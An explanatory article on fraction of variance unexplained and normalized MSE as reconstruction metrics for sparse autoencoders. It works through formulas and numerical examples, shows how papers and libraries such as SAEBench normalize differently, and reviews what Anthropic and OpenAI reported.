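# Fraction of variance unexplained and normalized MSE as measures of sparse autoencoder reconstruction

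## How squared error becomes a fraction of variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the variation in a dataset a model fails to reproduce. It comes from regression analysis, where it equals 1 − R². Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use it to score sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that approximate another network's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. FVU expresses the error in this approximation as a share of the total variation.

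A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Many SAEs reconstruct activations from the residual stream of a transformer, the standard design for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream at a given depth as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

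The individual numbers in an activation are often hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each its own direction in activation space. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

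### Encoder, latents and decoder

An SAE approximates an activation x by a reconstruction x̂, which is a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each of the SAE's n units has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ that varies by token. There are usually many more units than dimensions in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. Many papers call the units "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses "latents" instead, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the language model may or may not represent.

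The encoder computes the strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, take as their baseline the encoder of Bricken and colleagues:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, b_enc shifts the point at which each latent switches on, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then computes x̂ = W_dec z + b, which is the weighted sum above with the directions as the columns of W_dec. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

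‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. This term pushes strengths towards zero, which keeps most latents off.

This penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active, so some of the reconstruction error comes from the penalty rather than from missing directions. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for better strengths. In the ReLU autoencoders, the strengths rose on average and the error fell noticeably. Their preferred design, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on ‖x − x̂‖² alone, without the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

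L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over tokens. In a TopK autoencoder, L0 equals k. In designs with a sparsity penalty, the penalty coefficient λ controls L0 indirectly, since a larger λ leaves fewer latents active and increases the error. Accepting a higher L0 can therefore improve a reconstruction score, so a score reported without L0 is close to meaningless. Lieberum and colleagues therefore train several SAEs of the same size at different values of λ and plot reconstruction quality against L0.

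Bricken and colleagues tried to combine the two numbers into one by looking for the decomposition that minimized the total information in the autoencoder and the data. This failed because the total did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed to the researchers. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could have a lower total than much sparser runs.

### Mean squared error and the problem of scale

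The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance over a dataset of N activations:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

Some authors also divide by the number of dimensions. This changes the MSE but not the ratio below, as long as they divide both its numerator and denominator by that number.

Raw MSE depends on the units of the activations. If we multiply every activation and every reconstruction by 10, each difference grows tenfold and the MSE grows a hundredfold, even though the SAE is no better or worse.

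Such differences are common. Lieberum and colleagues report that in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, the lengths of raw activation vectors can vary over "multiple orders of magnitude" between layers and sites. If one layer's activations are 100 times as long as another's, the same relative error gives an MSE 10,000 times as large. Activation lengths differ partly because each layer adds to the residual stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream's vectors therefore tend to get longer with depth, unless the additions systematically point against what is already there.

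Scale also complicates training. A λ that works well at one layer will be far too weak or too strong at another, where the squared-error term has a different size. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescale the activations at each site to a mean squared length of one before training. *FineScope* (2025), which uses SAEs to help choose training data, instead normalizes within the training loss, using a version of FVU computed on each batch. A common scale becomes more necessary as the number of SAEs grows. The second version of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, for example, has them on every layer of Gemma 3.

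### Dividing by the variance

An error is large or small only in comparison with something. The obvious comparison is with an SAE that has learned nothing about individual tokens and outputs the same vector c every time. Writing E for the average over the dataset and μ for the mean activation, the error of that SAE is

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − c‖²

(The cross term disappears because deviations from the mean average out to zero.) The last term is never negative, and it is zero when c equals μ. The best constant guess is therefore the mean, and its error is the variance of the activations, summed over all dimensions. FVU is the SAE's error divided by this one:

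FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

In regression terms, FVU = 1 − R², which is how *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes it. Other papers, such as *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. These are the standard definitions, but papers and software also use the same names for other formulas.

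For example, suppose one-dimensional activations take the values 1, 9, 11 and 19, and an SAE reconstructs each of them 0.5 too high, as 1.5, 9.5, 11.5 and 19.5.

- The mean is 10, and the squared deviations from it are 81, 1, 1 and 81, so the variance is 164/4 = 41.
- Each squared error is 0.25, so the MSE is 0.25.
- FVU is 0.25/41, or about 0.0061, and explained variance is about 99.4%.

The correlation between activations and reconstructions is perfect here, yet FVU is above zero. R² equals the squared correlation for a least-squares fit with an intercept, but not necessarily for an SAE.

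In this example, nearly all of the variance in the denominator comes from the two outer values. If we keep only 9 and 11, with the same errors of 0.5, the variance drops to 1 and FVU rises to 0.25. The SAE reconstructs those two activations as accurately as before, but they are closer together, so guessing the mean produces much less error. FVU therefore depends on the dataset as well as the SAE, and a few extreme activations can lower it considerably.

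An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean, and an FVU above 1 means it does worse. For example, an SAE that returned zero for all four numbers in the example above would have an MSE of 141 and an FVU of about 3.4.

FVU can exceed 1 with real models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The SAE's FVU was 0.22 on the original model. They then fine-tuned CLIP for image classification, and the same SAE's FVU rose to 1.28 (an R² of −0.28). When they averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, its FVU was 0.65. FVU rose because fine-tuning had moved the activations away from the ones the SAE had learned to reconstruct.

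### Scaling, rotation and stretching

FVU does not depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying both activations and reconstructions by a constant a multiplies the numerator and the denominator by a², so the ratio does not change. Adding the same fixed vector to both also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between vectors.

Rotation also leaves FVU unchanged, because it preserves distances. This is sensible for a measure applied to the residual stream, since a score that depended on the choice of axes would partly reflect an arbitrary convention. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged axes, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

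Stretching some directions more than others is a different matter. Pick any set of perpendicular axes. Both the squared error and the variance are sums over those axes, so FVU is a weighted average:

FVU = w₁FVU₁ + w₂FVU₂ + … + w_d FVU_d

Here d is the number of dimensions, FVUⱼ is the fraction of variance unexplained along axis j, and wⱼ is that axis's share of the total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this identity to separate the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, from the other directions.

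Suppose activations vary along two axes, each with a variance of 1, and an SAE leaves 1% of the variance unexplained along the first and 50% along the second. Overall FVU is 0.51/2, or about 0.26. Scaling both activations and reconstructions tenfold along the first axis raises its variance to 100 and its error to 1. The fraction unexplained along each axis stays the same, but overall FVU drops to 1.5/101, or about 0.015, because it weights each axis by its variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a low-variance direction badly with little effect on overall FVU, however much the model uses that direction.

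### More latents, more active latents

Reconstruction gets easier as L0 rises because d independent directions are enough to write any vector in a d-dimensional space exactly. An SAE that can use nearly that many latents on every token hardly has to select among them. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of latents active per token, approaches the dimension of the model, so they restrict their formula for how error depends on k to small values of k. Their tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, suggest that the extra accuracy can have a drawback. As k rose, deleting a single latent had increasingly concentrated effects on the model's output, which they took as a good sign, but this trend reversed at k = 512.

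Adding latents while holding L0 fixed also lowers the error. When L0 is 1, the choice of latent conveys 10 bits of information about the activation if there are 1,024 latents, and 20 bits if there are about a million. Gao and colleagues describe this as a looser information bottleneck, and conclude that MSE is "not a fair comparison" between SAEs with different numbers of latents. Normalizing the error does not correct for the difference in the number of latents.

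They also imagine an SAE with infinitely many latents, of which only one may be active on each token. Its latents can cover every direction, so each activation has a latent that points the same way and only needs to be scaled to the right length. FVU is then 0 and L0 is 1, so no SAE could do better on the usual plot of error against sparsity. But this SAE is a lookup table that does not break activations into shared parts or reveal any structure in them. Nobody trains anything close to this, yet the extreme case shows that a better position on that plot need not mean a better decomposition.

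### Measures of behaviour

All of the quantities so far compare vectors with vectors. To find out whether the model still works, researchers run it on text, replace the activations at one point with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The model's prediction loss in this condition is the downstream loss. Lieberum and colleagues report its increase over the normal loss as their primary measure of fidelity, with FVU as a secondary one. Loss recovered puts the same result on a percentage scale, using a run in which zeros replace the activations:

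loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.1 with reconstructions and 5.0 with zeros, then loss recovered is 95%. The percentage depends heavily on the loss with zeros. If that were 13.0, the same reconstructions would score 99%. Gao and colleagues object to the measure because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions can score well.

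## How the normalization differs between papers and software

Reconstruction scores depend on a baseline, as loss recovered does, and on several other choices that papers often don't state. Two researchers can therefore report different values of "explained variance" for the same SAE on the same activations.

The four-number example from the previous section shows how far apart those numbers can be. The activations are 1, 9, 11 and 19, their mean μ is 10, and every reconstruction is 0.5 too high. Writing e = x̂ − x for the error on one activation, five formulas give these scores:

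| Version | Formula | Score | Where an error of a given size costs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard FVU | E‖e‖² / E‖x − μ‖² | 0.0061 | The same on every token |
| Zero baseline | E‖e‖² / E‖x‖² | 0.0018 | The same on every token |
| Per-token ratios, mean baseline | E[‖e‖² / ‖x − μ‖²] | 0.127 | Tokens near the mean (9 and 11) |
| Per-token ratios, zero baseline | E[‖e‖² / ‖x‖²] | 0.064 | Tokens with short activations (1) |
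| Variance of the error | E‖e − E[e]‖² / E‖x − μ‖² | 0 | Tokens whose error differs from the average error |

As explained variance, the same reconstruction scores anywhere from 87.3% to 100%.

### Mean baseline or zero baseline

Some authors divide the MSE by the average squared length of the activations, which is the error of an SAE that always outputs zero. The two baselines are linked by

E‖x‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ‖²

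In the example, the mean square (141) is the variance (41) plus the squared mean (100). The zero-baseline score can therefore never exceed FVU, and it is much lower when the mean is large compared with the spread around it. An SAE can lower this score by reproducing the mean, which the decoder's fixed vector can do with no latents active. An SAE that always returned 10 would have an FVU of 1 but a zero-baseline score of 41/141, or 0.29, which a paper could report as 71% explained.

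The gap is smaller in real activations, though still noticeable. Stefan Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorted activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster. At first he forgot to subtract the mean when computing the variance, and correcting this lowered explained variance from 88.9% to 85.7% at layer 3 and from 80.4% to 72.0% at layer 4. Whichever clustering method he used, the unexplained share before the correction was about 0.78 times the share after it at layer 3, and about 0.70 times at layer 4. This follows from the identity above, because the ratio depends only on the activations. The ratios imply that the squared length of the mean was about 22% of the average squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4.

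The baseline can also be the error of another model. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether the latents active on earlier tokens help reconstruct later ones, and reports an R² whose denominator is the error of the SAE without that help. An R² of 0.1 here means that the addition removed a tenth of the remaining error, for example by lowering the FVU from 0.20 to 0.18.

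### Averaging the ratios of single tokens

Standard FVU sums over all tokens before dividing. The alternative divides separately for each token and then averages:

(1/N) Σ ‖eᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

Standard FVU also averages these ratios, but it weights each token by its share of the total variance. In the example, 1 and 19 each have a ratio of 0.0031 and a weight of about 49%, while 9 and 11 each have a ratio of 0.25 and a weight of only 0.6%. With equal weights, 9 and 11 contribute nearly 99% of the score. With equal weights and a zero baseline, the activation 1 contributes about 98% of it.

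The choice of normalization can reverse a ranking. A second SAE with errors of 1 on the two outer activations and 0.1 on the two inner ones has a standard FVU of 0.0123, twice that of the first SAE. But its per-token score is 0.011, less than a tenth of the first SAE's 0.127.

Computing one ratio per batch and then averaging over batches falls between the two, and the result depends on how the data is batched. If the batches are (1, 9) and (11, 19), and each uses its own mean, the variance within each is 16 and the score is 0.0156. Large, well-shuffled batches bring the result close to standard FVU.

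### SAELens and SAEBench

In 2025 Heimersheim published a notice that two widely used tools, SAELens and SAEBench, averaged per-token ratios. SAELens is a library for training and evaluating SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the de facto standard suite for evaluating them.

Heimersheim found this difference because it had distorted one of his own results. He had compared his clusters with SAEs, using SAEBench scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their evaluations. A cluster assignment is like an SAE with an L0 of 1, yet the clusters seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched. But he had scored the clusters with a ratio of sums, while SAEBench had scored the SAEs with per-token ratios. When he used the same definition for both, the clusters explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much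 as the simplest SAEs and less than better designs, which often exceeded 90%. He concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

For each token, the code computed one minus the ratio of the residual sum of squares to the total sum of squares, with both sums taken over the token's dimensions. A later line averaged the results over tokens. The line that computes the ratio looks like the textbook formula, and one reader who looked up the code initially took it for the standard calculation.

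Another argued that this must be a bug, not a second definition, since the result is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. Heimersheim had the impression that people saw the formulas as alternatives to choose between, although he found the standard one more principled. He and a colleague, Lucius Bushnaq, could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token version measures. The objection is at least right that the name is wrong. If the example included an activation of 10.01 and the mean stayed at 10, an error of 0.5 would give that activation a ratio of 2,500. Activations that close to the mean are probably rare in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which may be why the scores looked plausible.

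Heimersheim also plotted the two versions against each other for a number of SAEs. They were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio between them differed between layers 3 and 4. A simple model accounts for this. If the size of an SAE's errors is unrelated to how far the activations lie from the mean, then

per-token score / FVU = E‖x − μ‖² × E[1 / ‖x − μ‖²]

The right-hand side does not depend on the SAE, so the factor is the same for every SAE on a layer but differs between layers. In the example it is about 20.8. Comparisons between SAEs on one layer therefore mostly remain valid, as Heimersheim concluded, provided that everyone uses the same formula. The proportionality should fail for an SAE that reconstructs activations near the mean unusually well or badly, like the second SAE above. Comparisons between layers are unreliable even when everyone uses the same formula.

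Heimersheim wrote that he was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both, and that SAELens would probably get the same change. A score from either tool is ambiguous unless the paper gives the version that produced it. SAELens had changed such calculations before, and an early entry in its changelog lists a fix to the MSE and a new option for normalizing activations.

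### Errors with a constant offset

General-purpose statistics software often puts the variance of the error in the numerator where FVU has the mean squared error. Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*, the documentation for a function in its TorchMetrics library, gives the formula as 1 − Var(y − ŷ)/Var(y). The two numerators differ by the squared length of the average error:

E‖e − E[e]‖² = E‖e‖² − ‖E[e]‖²

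In the example, the average error is 0.5. Its square, 0.25, is the entire MSE, so the score drops to 0. An SAE that shifted every activation by 500 would also score 0. According to the documentation of PerMetrics, another library of evaluation metrics, this version of explained variance and R² are equal only when the errors average zero. A developer reported the same inconsistency in Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, and proposed switching to the sum of squared errors.

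Some SAE research also uses the variance version. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, an online report of training runs, calculates the fraction of variance explained from the variance of the error, summed over all dimensions and divided by the summed variance of the activations.

This difference should matter little for a well-trained SAE on data like its training data. The decoder's bias can absorb any constant offset, which lowers the squared error, so training pushes the average error towards zero. The formulas give different values when the activations shift after training. For example, when Morelli and colleagues tested an SAE on a fine-tuned CLIP model, the variance version would have left out whatever part of the new error was the same for every image.

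### One score for all dimensions, or one for each

Standard FVU also pools all dimensions before dividing. Heimersheim mentions another version in use, which computes FVU separately for each dimension and takes the plain average:

(1/d) Σⱼ E[eⱼ²] / Var(xⱼ)

Common software also treats multiple outputs this way, but with the variance of the error in the numerator. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* and TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance* both average uniformly over outputs by default. Applying either to SAE reconstructions with the default settings therefore departs from standard FVU in both the averaging and the numerator. TorchMetrics also lists a variance-weighted average, which restores the pooling but not the mean squared error.

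The plain average gives every dimension equal weight, whether it barely varies or accounts for most of the variance. In the previous section's two-axis example, the SAE left 1% of the variance unexplained along an axis with a variance of 100, and 50% along an axis with a variance of 1. Pooled FVU was 0.015, while the plain average is 0.255. Stretching either axis doesn't change the plain average.

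But the plain average changes when the axes are rotated. If neither the activations nor the errors are correlated between the two axes, rotating both by 45 degrees gives each new axis a variance of 50.5 and an error of 0.75. The plain average falls from 0.255 to 0.015, although every distance stays the same. This is a serious drawback in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. The score is also undefined for a dimension that never varies. By default, scikit-learn assigns such a dimension an explained variance of 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise, and includes that value in the average.

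### Rescaling the activations first

Many researchers rescale activations before training, often by a single constant for the whole dataset. An older version of SAELens had an option to rescale them to an average length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Anthropic describes scaling to the same average length in an update on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Rescaling by a constant does not affect FVU, but a raw MSE cannot be interpreted without knowing the constant.

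Rescaling each token separately, by contrast, removes all information about length. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) divides each language model activation by its own length before training. In the one-dimensional example, all four activations would become 1, so their variance would be zero and FVU would be undefined. With more dimensions, the directions still vary, and FVU measures how well the SAE reproduces them, with every token counting equally.

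Dividing an activation and its reconstruction by the activation's length changes the squared error to ‖e‖²/‖x‖², which is the per-token ratio with a zero baseline. The plain MSE on rescaled activations therefore equals the average of this ratio, or 0.064 in the example. Scaling the reconstructions back to their original lengths before scoring would restore the influence of long activations.

There is a case for ignoring length. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper on how SAE encoders select latents, points out that transformer layers normalize their input before using it, so an encoder that responds to length detects something those layers discard. Length still affects later computation, though, because the same addition to the residual stream changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Neither choice is plainly wrong, but an FVU computed on rescaled tokens is not comparable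 with one computed on raw activations.

### Dividing the training loss by the variance

Normalization can also be applied to the training loss, which changes the SAE itself and not only its score. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 small that he trained on the squared error divided by the variance of the activations in each batch, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A researcher who had trained other SAEs objected in the discussion that this makes the meaning of the sparsity coefficient λ depend on the scale of the activations.

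Suppose all activations become 10 times as long and the decoder directions keep their length. The strengths of the latents must then grow tenfold to produce the same reconstruction, and the penalty λ‖z‖₁ grows with them. The effect on the balance depends on the reconstruction term:

| Reconstruction term | Growth of this term | Growth of the penalty | Coefficient that keeps the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
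| ‖e‖² | 100 times | 10 times | 10λ |
| ‖e‖² / variance | None | 10 times | λ/10 |
| ‖e‖ | 10 times | 10 times | λ |

As activations grow, a fixed sparsity coefficient λ therefore becomes too weak with plain squared error, but too strong when the error is divided by the variance. With the normalized error, SAEs on later layers, where activations tend to have larger norms, come out sparser than intended. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained with the same coefficient on different layers of GPT-2 small ended up with very different sparsity.

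The critic preferred the unsquared error ‖e‖, which the dictionary_learning library used, but noted that the learning rate might then need adjusting because the whole loss grows with the activations. Rescaling the dataset by one constant before training also solves the problem.

A simpler discrepancy in the same exchange was that both researchers had averaged the squared error over dimensions as well as tokens. This made their MSEs too low by factors of 768 and 512, the widths of their respective models. Correcting this in the training code would have meant raising λ by the same factor to keep the balance between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The critic suggested that reporting the percentage of variance explained might be better than reporting MSE.

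### Combining several layers

Some SAEs reconstruct more than one layer, so a single score requires choosing how to combine the layers. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one SAE on four blocks of the image model SDXL. They divided each block's data by its own constant and computed FVU within each block as a ratio of sums, which gave 0.403, 0.455, 0.364 and 0.379. Their headline figure of 0.400 is the unweighted mean of the four.

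Pooling errors and variances over the blocks, with a separate mean for each block, would have given a value between 0.364 and 0.455. On raw activations, the blocks with the most variance would have largely determined the result. For example, if one block has a variance of 100 and an FVU of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.5, the pooled FVU is 0.104 and the plain average is 0.3.

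Using one mean for all layers is worse, because the differences between layers then count as variance that the SAE has explained. For example, if two layers have one-dimensional activations with means of 0 and 10, and each has a variance of 1 and an MSE of 0.5, then the FVU of each layer is 0.5. The variance around their common mean of 5 is 26, so the combined FVU is only 0.019.

The question also came up in the discussion of Heimersheim's notice, for crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. One participant advised against joining the layers into a single long vector, since their lengths and variances may be very different. They suggested computing FVU for each layer, averaging the values if they are similar, and otherwise reporting them separately. That seems right, and printing the separate values takes little space even when they are similar.

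### What a paper needs to report

A name such as "explained variance" or "normalized MSE" does not identify a formula, so a paper has to print the formula and show which sums run over tokens and which over dimensions. For the score to be reproducible, it also has to give:

- the baseline and, if this is a mean, whether it comes from the whole dataset or from each batch;
- any rescaling, and whether the score refers to activations before or after it;
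- the text, its context length, and which tokens the evaluation leaves out, since the first token of a text can have an extremely long activation;
- the layer and L0;
- the version of any library that computed the score.

*FineScope* gives a plain squared-error training loss in its main text and leaves the details of its normalized loss to a supplement. A reader who copied the printed loss would train a different SAE, even with the same λ.

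Papers could clear up much of this ambiguity by reporting four numbers next to the score: the MSE, the average squared length of the activations, the squared length of their mean, and the squared length of the average error. In the example, these are 0.25, 141, 100 and 0.25. Readers can use them to compute standard FVU, the zero-baseline score and the variance version, but need the activations to compute the per-token and per-dimension versions.

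## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic and OpenAI measured reconstruction differently in their main early SAE results, published in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic mainly reported loss recovered in 2023 and variance explained in May 2024. OpenAI reported normalized MSE, and also expressed how much worse the language model performed with the SAE's reconstructions as an equivalent cut in training compute.

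### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, not on the residual stream. They tried and failed to find a single combined measure, so they relied on four guides: whether the latents made sense when they read through them, how often each latent was active, how the method performed on toy data with known answers, and MSE. They wanted a low MSE because they were trying to explain what the MLP layer does.

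The main figure in "Towards Monosemanticity" was loss recovered. Run A/1, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss added by deleting the MLP's output. Run A/5, with 32 times as many latents, recovered 94.5%.

They advised taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rarer latents, with each further gain in loss recovered requiring more of them, so the missing 21% could involve far more than 21% of the latents there are to find. Some latents were also hard to interpret, but they still count toward loss recovered. They also considered the percentage an overestimate, because a model with its MLP deleted may be an "especially bad baseline". In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. This caveat is the most serious, because if a much smaller layer can recover as much of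 the loss, a high percentage doesn't show that the SAE has captured most of what the original layer computes.

To address uninterpretable latents, they suggested replacing activations with values predicted from written explanations of the latents. They estimated that the simplest version, with 100,000 latents, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues later tried a much cheaper version on GPT-2 small, using short token patterns as the explanations. These patterns explained more of the model's predictions than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens did.

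Bricken and colleagues print a training loss that sums the squared error over the 512 dimensions, but add in a note that they averaged it. The sparsity penalty is a sum in both versions, so the coefficient of 0.004 that they list for A/5 corresponds to 0.004 × 512, or about 2.05, in the printed formula. Using 0.004 there would make the penalty 512 times too weak and produce far too many active latents.

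### Nine runs from April 2024

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, includes a revised training method and a table of results. The team first rescales each dataset by one constant so that its vectors have an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. This makes the sparsity coefficient λ comparable across transformers of different sizes. All nine SAEs in the table have 131,072 latents.

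| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
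| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The correlation between normalized MSE and loss recovered, calculated from the table, is −0.99. An increase of 0.01 in normalized MSE goes with a drop of about 0.7 percentage points in loss recovered. Loss recovered falls with each increase in normalized MSE except one, where the SAE with a normalized MSE of 0.068 recovers slightly more loss than the one at 0.066.

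This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Within each group of three runs, λ is the only setting that differs, and a smaller λ improves both measures by letting more latents be active. The table therefore shows that both measures respond to sparsity, but not whether they would agree about two SAEs with the same L0.

Anthropic does not define normalized MSE in the note that contains the table. The error could be divided by the variance of the activations, which gives the FVU, or by their mean square, and the choice could matter a lot for the MLP rows. The neurons in the 2023 model end in a ReLU, so their activations are never negative and their mean is above zero. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of the tokens and 1 on the other half, its mean square is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so dividing by the mean square gives half the FVU. If it outputs 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0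 on the rest, the two scores differ by only 10%. The 0.031 in the first row might therefore be an FVU of 0.031 or correspond to a considerably higher one.

L0 was also less stable than the other quantities. In some cases, when the team trained for twice as long with half as many latents, L0 fell by 30% while the MSE changed by less than 1%. The team therefore advised caution when comparing runs by L0 and MSE, and judged changes to its method mainly by the training loss.

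Elsewhere in the same collection, Anthropic proposes a training loss that takes account of how the language model uses its activations. It adds a penalty proportional to

|(x − x̂) · g|

where g is the gradient of the language model's loss, which gives the effect of a small change along each dimension. Suppose g is (0, 3). Errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a squared length of 0.25, but the penalty is 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The proposal also included a penalty to make the latents' estimated effects on the loss sparse. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents seemed about as good as the usual ones, which the team did not regard as settling the matter.

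### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's public models. For all three SAEs, they report that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. If "variance" has its standard meaning, FVU was at most 0.35.

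These bounds apply to all three SAEs, so they do not show how much the larger ones improved on the smallest. The nominal sizes also overstate how many latents were in use. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle SAE and 2% in the smallest. This leaves roughly 12 million latents in use in the largest SAE.

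Templeton and colleagues give no formula next to the 65% figure. If they used a zero baseline, the FVU could be well above 0.35. For example, according to Heimersheim's figures, the squared mean made up about 30% of the average squared length at layer 4 of Pythia-70M. With that proportion, a zero-baseline score of 0.35 would be an FVU of 0.50. Templeton and colleagues also didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't tell how 300 active latents compare with the number of dimensions in its residual stream.

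The May description of the rescaling also differs slightly from the one in April. It sets the average *squared* length to the number of dimensions, while the April note sets the average length to the square root of that number. In the four-number example from earlier sections, the April version divides every activation by 10, giving an MSE of 0.0025, and the May version divides by √141, or about 11.9, giving 0.0018. The second value equals the zero-baseline score, as the MSE per dimension always does under the May version. The difference is small when activations have similar lengths, but it changes the meaning of λ as well as the MSE.

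Templeton and colleagues used the training loss to choose the size of the SAEs and the length of training. The compute needed for training grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so they needed a single number to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two. MSE alone would have favored SAEs with many active latents. They had no gold standard for quality, but had found that SAEs with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. They had "little confidence" that this measure was the best available.

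The training loss can't replace FVU, however, because SAEs with the same loss can have different reconstruction errors. With λ = 5, an SAE with an MSE of 20 and a total latent strength of 4 has a loss of 20 + 5 × 4 = 40. An SAE with half that MSE and a total strength of 6 has the same loss. Anthropic points out in the April notes that losses at different values of λ are not comparable at all.

### OpenAI's normalized MSE

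Gao and colleagues define their measure as the MSE divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Before computing it, they take each token's activation, subtract the average of its own numbers, and scale the result to a length of 1. For example, (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3, so it becomes (−2, −1, 3) and then about (−0.53, −0.27, 0.80). The activation (10, 20, 60) becomes the same vector.

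Like other per-token rescaling, this gives every token equal weight, which reduces the influence of the first tokens in a text.

Because every processed activation has a length of 1, the variance is 1 − ‖μ‖², and their measure can be written as

normalized MSE = MSE / (1 − ‖μ‖²)

This is standard FVU, but for the processed activations.

The usage example in *Sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's code repository for this work, uses the same name for a different measure. It prints a separate ratio for each token, with a zero baseline, and does not average them. On processed activations, the average would be the plain MSE, so if ‖μ‖² were 0.3, a score of 0.20 by the paper's definition would become 0.14. The example also uses raw activations from GPT-2 small, so its output is not comparable with the paper's figures even after averaging.

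### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of various sizes on GPT-4 until their error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for normalized MSE as a function of the number of latents n and the number active per token k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as n grows. The second depends only on k, so in this formula adding latents does not reduce that error.

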